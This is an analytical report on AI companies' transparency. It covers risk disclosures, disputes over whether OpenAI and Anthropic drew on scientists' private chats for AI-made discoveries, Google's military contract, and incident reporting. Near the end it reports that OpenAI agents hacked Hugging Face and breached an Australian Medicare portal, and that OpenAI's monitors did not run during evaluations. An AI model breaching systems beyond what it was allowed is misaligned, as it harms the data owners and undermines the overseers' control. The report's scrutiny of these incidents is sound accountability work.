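Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who was likely to be harmed. Their filings covered the risk behind 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

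Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, although harms to society remained almost entirely absent. The overall share was 50 per cent when the researchers sorted risks into 24 categories, but 42 per cent when they used seven broader ones.

The comparison leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. It also relies on incidents that reached the news. Filings are meant to inform investors, so a company can usually leave out a harm that costs it nothing without breaking the law. Allmendinger and colleagues treat the missing warnings as a lack of disclosure, not as violations of the law. An omission also does not show that the company had studied the harm and hidden the result.

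If filings omit most real harms to society, the absence of a warning is hardly any reassurance. For example, a reader might start out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that a company poses a disinformation risk. If filings omit 98 per cent of real harms and this company's filing doesn't mention disinformation, the reader should still put the chance at about 49 per cent, even if safe companies never mention it.

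*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a wider search, which covered annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the largest 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged that a system might act against its developers' intentions. Saeri and colleagues caution that a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk and do nothing about it.

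### Registering studies and listing refused papers

Medical researchers register clinical trials publicly, partly so that a company cannot run several and report only the one that went well. Journals that publish research on technology do not usually require registration. Without a register, the reader in the worked example, who sees one favourable paper, cannot tell whether the company ran one study or five. If a register lists only that study, the probability that the chatbot is harmful is 20 per cent. If it lists five, and the company publishes every favourable result, the other four must have reported harm, and the probability is 98 per cent.

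Registration works less well when a company already holds the data. The company can analyze the data privately and then register only the studies whose results it expects to like. Researchers also depart from their registered plans, and one of Meta's election studies disclosed about three dozen departures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore want independent supervision from data collection to publication. They also suggest that journals require company experiments on people to have approval from an independent ethics board, because the approval process would leave a record of studies that were never published.

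The assumption that matters most in the example is why the company withholds papers. The company could address it by publishing a list of the papers it refused to release, with each paper's subject, the reason for refusal and whether the main result was favourable. A company that blocks favourable and unfavourable results equally often would benefit from publishing one, because readers would stop treating its silence as a sign of harm. If even the subjects are sensitive, an outside evaluator could read the refused papers and confirm the totals, much as METR already states whether a company's redactions affected its conclusions.

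Compulsory disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for harm. Platformer reports that Meta sharply reduced its internal research and data sharing after the former employee Frances Haugen leaked documents in 2021. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that companies could at least disclose which experiments they run, if not the results. But a company that stops doing research has no experiments to disclose, so outsiders also need data of their own. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes giving approved academics limited samples of the records AI systems produce in use, and giving accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand the remaining records.

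Under its settlement, Meta will share data with an independent research foundation, but only from users who consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Teenagers who consent may differ from those who refuse, particularly if those who refuse have something painful to hide. An independent auditor will also have access to Meta's internal documents. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the auditor's findings, but an expert quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects the full reports to stay confidential. Parents would then have to rely on the summaries to judge whether the apps had become safer.

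## How the disputes have affected trust in AI companies and their tools

Nobody seems to have measured how a dispute over suppressed research changes trust in an AI company. The closest surveys measure broader attitudes. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, cites an NBC News poll in which 26 per cent of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. The poll does not measure trust in the companies, because someone may dislike AI for threatening her job and still believe OpenAI's safety reports. People may also use ChatGPT every day without believing those reports. Angelo links the hostility to warnings about lost jobs, rising electricity bills and dangers to children, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a withheld paper even in a poll about the companies themselves.

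To isolate the effect of these disputes on trust, researchers could show everyone the same favourable safety study, tell a random half that the company had refused to publish another one, and ask both groups how far they believed the first. Until somebody does this, the evidence is mostly the petitions after Gebru's departure, the fear Korbak described among his former colleagues at OpenAI, and a series of complaints since September 2026 from scientists who use AI tools. Because people who complain publicly are not a random sample, their complaints show that some users have lost trust, but not how many.

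The scientists' complaints are about unpublished ideas they typed into a chatbot or coding tool. A company's promise not to exploit those ideas is as hard for outsiders to check as its reasons for refusing to publish a paper.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, in theory, speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blow-up, and OpenAI's system proved that it can happen.

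Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been collaborating privately towards the same goal. In mid-August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. They used several AI models, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones, and about 88 hours later, a group of about 10,000 AI agents had the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI then spoke to Buckmaster, who published his account of the conversations on 7 September. He asked whether the model had trained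 on the pair's Codex sessions and says he got no answer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* also quotes him as writing, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because both proofs apply an external force to the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, and as far as Buckmaster knew, almost nobody else was pursuing it. He thought a model would not arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. The shared approach is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the official problem's four versions allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave those two to separate groups of agents. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, where they could have read earlier research on forced fluids. A detail that appeared in the pair's drafts but nowhere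 in print would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly and that its own blow-up for the Euler equations used no external force.

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. The next evening it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but leaves out most of the year Buckmaster had spent on the project, and the statement did not mention Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI may have checked its records between the two statements, but the second would have been more convincing if the company had explained what it checked.

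Buckmaster and Alpöge's work influenced OpenAI in one undisputed way. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted OpenAI's attempt. This is close to what Bostrom called an idea hazard, because the pair could have lost part of their lead to a rumour even if nobody at OpenAI had read their drafts.

### The argument over Alpöge's name

Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who joined the calls on OpenAI's behalf, pressed him to drop his co-author, Alpöge. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge "removed from authorship" and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he might go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

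In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replied that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He said the two sides were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had retracted it during the call. Altman said everyone on his team had acted with integrity.

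The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggested. Buckmaster's statement also describes a proposal for him to write up OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result alone, after he and Alpöge had posted their own Euler paper. If Buckmaster remembers correctly, the pressure probably concerned OpenAI's proof, not the pair's. The proposal would still have left Alpöge off the paper that most people would remember. The remark about Buckmaster's career was alarming whatever Bubeck meant by it, because OpenAI has far more money and influence than a professor.

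OpenAI's published account partly supports Buckmaster on human input. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". OpenAI later said its staff had moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, given them the Euler solution and passed the best ideas between groups. The staff therefore did a good deal of steering, though they may have contributed little mathematics, since Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

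### Andreas Thom's chats

OpenAI's admission that it could not rule out an influence through training revived an older complaint. In August it had announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra. One was the first known "non-sofic" group, which simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Dresden University of Technology, had spent months discussing related methods with ChatGPT. He asked OpenAI's researchers whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while it worked. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, Mark Sellke of OpenAI answered, "that did not happen."

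Thom thinks OpenAI's reply addressed only the second of his two questions. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he called the reply dishonest in hindsight after reading the company's more cautious statement about Buckmaster. He doesn't claim to have proof that OpenAI used his chats. He wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial, because nobody else has the records. He also argues that removing a user's name from a chat doesn't remove the mathematical idea.

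Thom was surprised that Astra had extended his approach, when most researchers favoured a different one, but he had already published much of it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces the key step to a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, which Thom co-wrote. A model with access to both could have combined them without seeing a private chat. Other mathematicians complained about the use of published work. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said another of the ten proofs presented an argument from his 2016 paper as its own. OpenAI said it would make small updates to the paper, and it corrected a press release that had claimed there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

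OpenAI's privacy settings do not settle Thom's question. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on those from business accounts, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. Thom opted out on 29 June, but Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí* explains that opting out covers only new conversations, so his earlier ones may have remained available for training.

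### Mario Rodríguez Mestre and Claude

Later in September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

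Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same enzymes since 2022. He had not published his findings but had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article from the *New York Times*, reports that the newspaper's journalists saw messages and other records that seemed to confirm how extensively he had used Claude. Rodríguez Mestre was particularly struck that Anthropic's agents had picked out the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier.

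Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biologists had no access to them. The second claim needs explaining, because The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, relaying a 404 Media investigation, reports that Anthropic confirmed people review real conversations to improve its models if the users have opted in. Anthropic may not count such reviews as training on transcripts, or it may have been referring only to the model in its biology laboratory. It would also help to know whether Mestre had opted in.

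Mestre says he cannot prove that Anthropic used his data, and he doesn't think this is the more likely explanation. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he suggests that Anthropic's scientists may have already known about the sequences and steered Claude towards them. That is possible, because he had discussed the work with colleagues for years, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems. Mestre is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers some of the enzymes, and patent offices normally publish applications after about 18 months. But the filing may not have helped Claude much, because Mestre says his group recognised the accompanying pattern of RNA genes after the filing, and Anthropic considers that pattern Claude's main contribution.

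### Evidence that could settle the disputes

An unpublished idea could have reached the companies' systems in several ways, and a denial of one leaves the others open.

| Possible route | What the companies have said | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or agents opened the user's sessions | OpenAI and Anthropic deny it | Logs of who opened the account's data |
| The model trained on the user's chats | OpenAI first called this unlikely in Buckmaster's case, then impossible for his recent Codex prompts. Anthropic denies it. | The account's settings, and a search of the training data for phrases from the drafts |
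| Staff heard about the work from other people | OpenAI says rumours prompted its effort. Anthropic says it knew of no published work. | Every prompt, with its date, and internal messages |
| The system built on published research | OpenAI acknowledges its debt to Thom's earlier papers | Records of what the agents read |

The Next Web similarly asked which products and plans Buckmaster and Alpöge had used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and whether it would release its agents' logs. Buckmaster and Alpöge can answer the first question themselves, but the answers to the other two depend on OpenAI.

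OpenAI cannot publish its training data to defend itself, because the data may contain other people's conversations. An outside evaluator could search the data in confidence and publish the result. A search for exact phrases would miss a paraphrase, so a negative result would not be final, but it would give readers more evidence than a one-line email. The best test would be to retrain the model without the disputed chats and see whether it still found the proof, but that would cost far too much for a model of this size.

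So far, nobody has shown that either company took a scientist's private work. The overlaps have plausible innocent explanations, and Mestre himself prefers one that involves no use of his data. But the scientists were right to ask, and the companies would have seemed more trustworthy if their first answers had been precise.

### What scientists have done about it

Mestre is moving his projects from Claude to open-source models and has urged other scientists to look for alternatives. If he runs one of these models on his own computer, he no longer has to trust anybody's privacy policy. He may have to accept a weaker model, and most scientists will probably not switch unless they have something valuable to protect.

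The labs have lost the trust of some mathematicians who once welcomed AI tools, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. The signatories warned that the race to solve famous problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, so they didn't necessarily fear that OpenAI reads people's drafts. Some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed and that the objections "will not age well".

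OpenAI then helped assemble an independent advisory group of mathematicians. The group asked AI companies to publish all their prompts and the agents' reasoning, and to stop testing closed models on hard research problems. In October OpenAI released 377 further results in more than 700 files. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the company described how the model had reached ten of them.

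When OpenAI published 700 mathematical works produced by AI, Andrew Sutherland of MIT wanted it to also publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This is a familiar objection to selective publication. The Association for Human Mathematics called the mass release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, but Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed "a new era".

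Mathematicians also objected when OpenAI withheld a proof. On 26 October the company announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that many mathematicians at a meeting in London that week thought the labs were breaking their promises of transparency. This complaint is consistent with the objection to a flood of hard-to-read proofs, because in both cases the mathematicians wanted results that they could check and understand.

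### Google's military contract

Some Google DeepMind employees lost trust in their company over how its customers would use its models. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to permit "all lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. About 250 Google employees then signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, now the company's chief scientist, to stop any Google deal that would allow either use.

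Alexander Turner, a research scientist who helped organise the petition, also sent executives a 25-page proposal with contract wording and ways to oversee the military's use of the models. He says senior managers insisted that Google would not sign such a deal. Google signed one about two months later, and Turner resigned. He considers the deal's restrictions even weaker than those in OpenAI's military contract and says they don't prevent the use of Google's AI in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who later drew attention to DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, also resigned over military work.

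Turner's account is one-sided, and he admits that readers cannot verify what he says about private conversations, but his argument about the word "lawful" does not depend on those conversations. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could analyse millions of people's records cheaply, so a promise to obey the law may still permit a great deal of surveillance. A promise of human oversight would be stronger, but engineers who cannot see how soldiers use a model would still have to trust that it was kept. Independent inspectors with security clearance could check whether the military kept to the limits and report violations without revealing operations. Employees might still object to the contract, but they would know its terms and how the military used the model.

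### Whether reporting incidents costs a company trust

Companies may fear that openness lowers trust. Angelo reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a newspaper in April that some public talk about AI's dangers was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Thom's case fits that fear. He came to regard OpenAI's flat denial as dishonest after the company admitted in a different case that it could not rule something out.

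OpenAI also drew criticism after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In August OpenAI published a technical report, in which it conceded that earlier signals could have triggered a quicker response, and it let METR investigate. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a follow-up letter from his office that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release.

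Staying silent probably wouldn't have spared OpenAI criticism, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI. Casar was asking for more disclosure. His letter shows that a partial account can lead to further demands, which may discourage a company from giving one, but it doesn't show that he would have trusted OpenAI more if it had published nothing.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The delay may have done OpenAI more damage than the breach. How much of the delay was OpenAI's fault depends on when the company noticed the breach.

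Hiding an incident protects a company's reputation only while nobody finds out, and these cases don't include any incidents that stayed hidden. They therefore can't show whether companies benefit from silence.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A company that has published none may have agents that misbehave at least as often. Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents in a year, and one detects and publishes 20 while the other detects four and publishes none. People who judge by published incidents will trust the second company more, although its agents are no safer and it knows much less about them. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged in September that the company's monitors used to run only on models in normal use, not during evaluations, so the number of incidents OpenAI could report depended partly on where it had looked.

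A customer needs to know how a company searches for incidents, how many it finds and how quickly it tells the people affected. That information might raise or lower her trust in the company, but it would give that trust a better basis.
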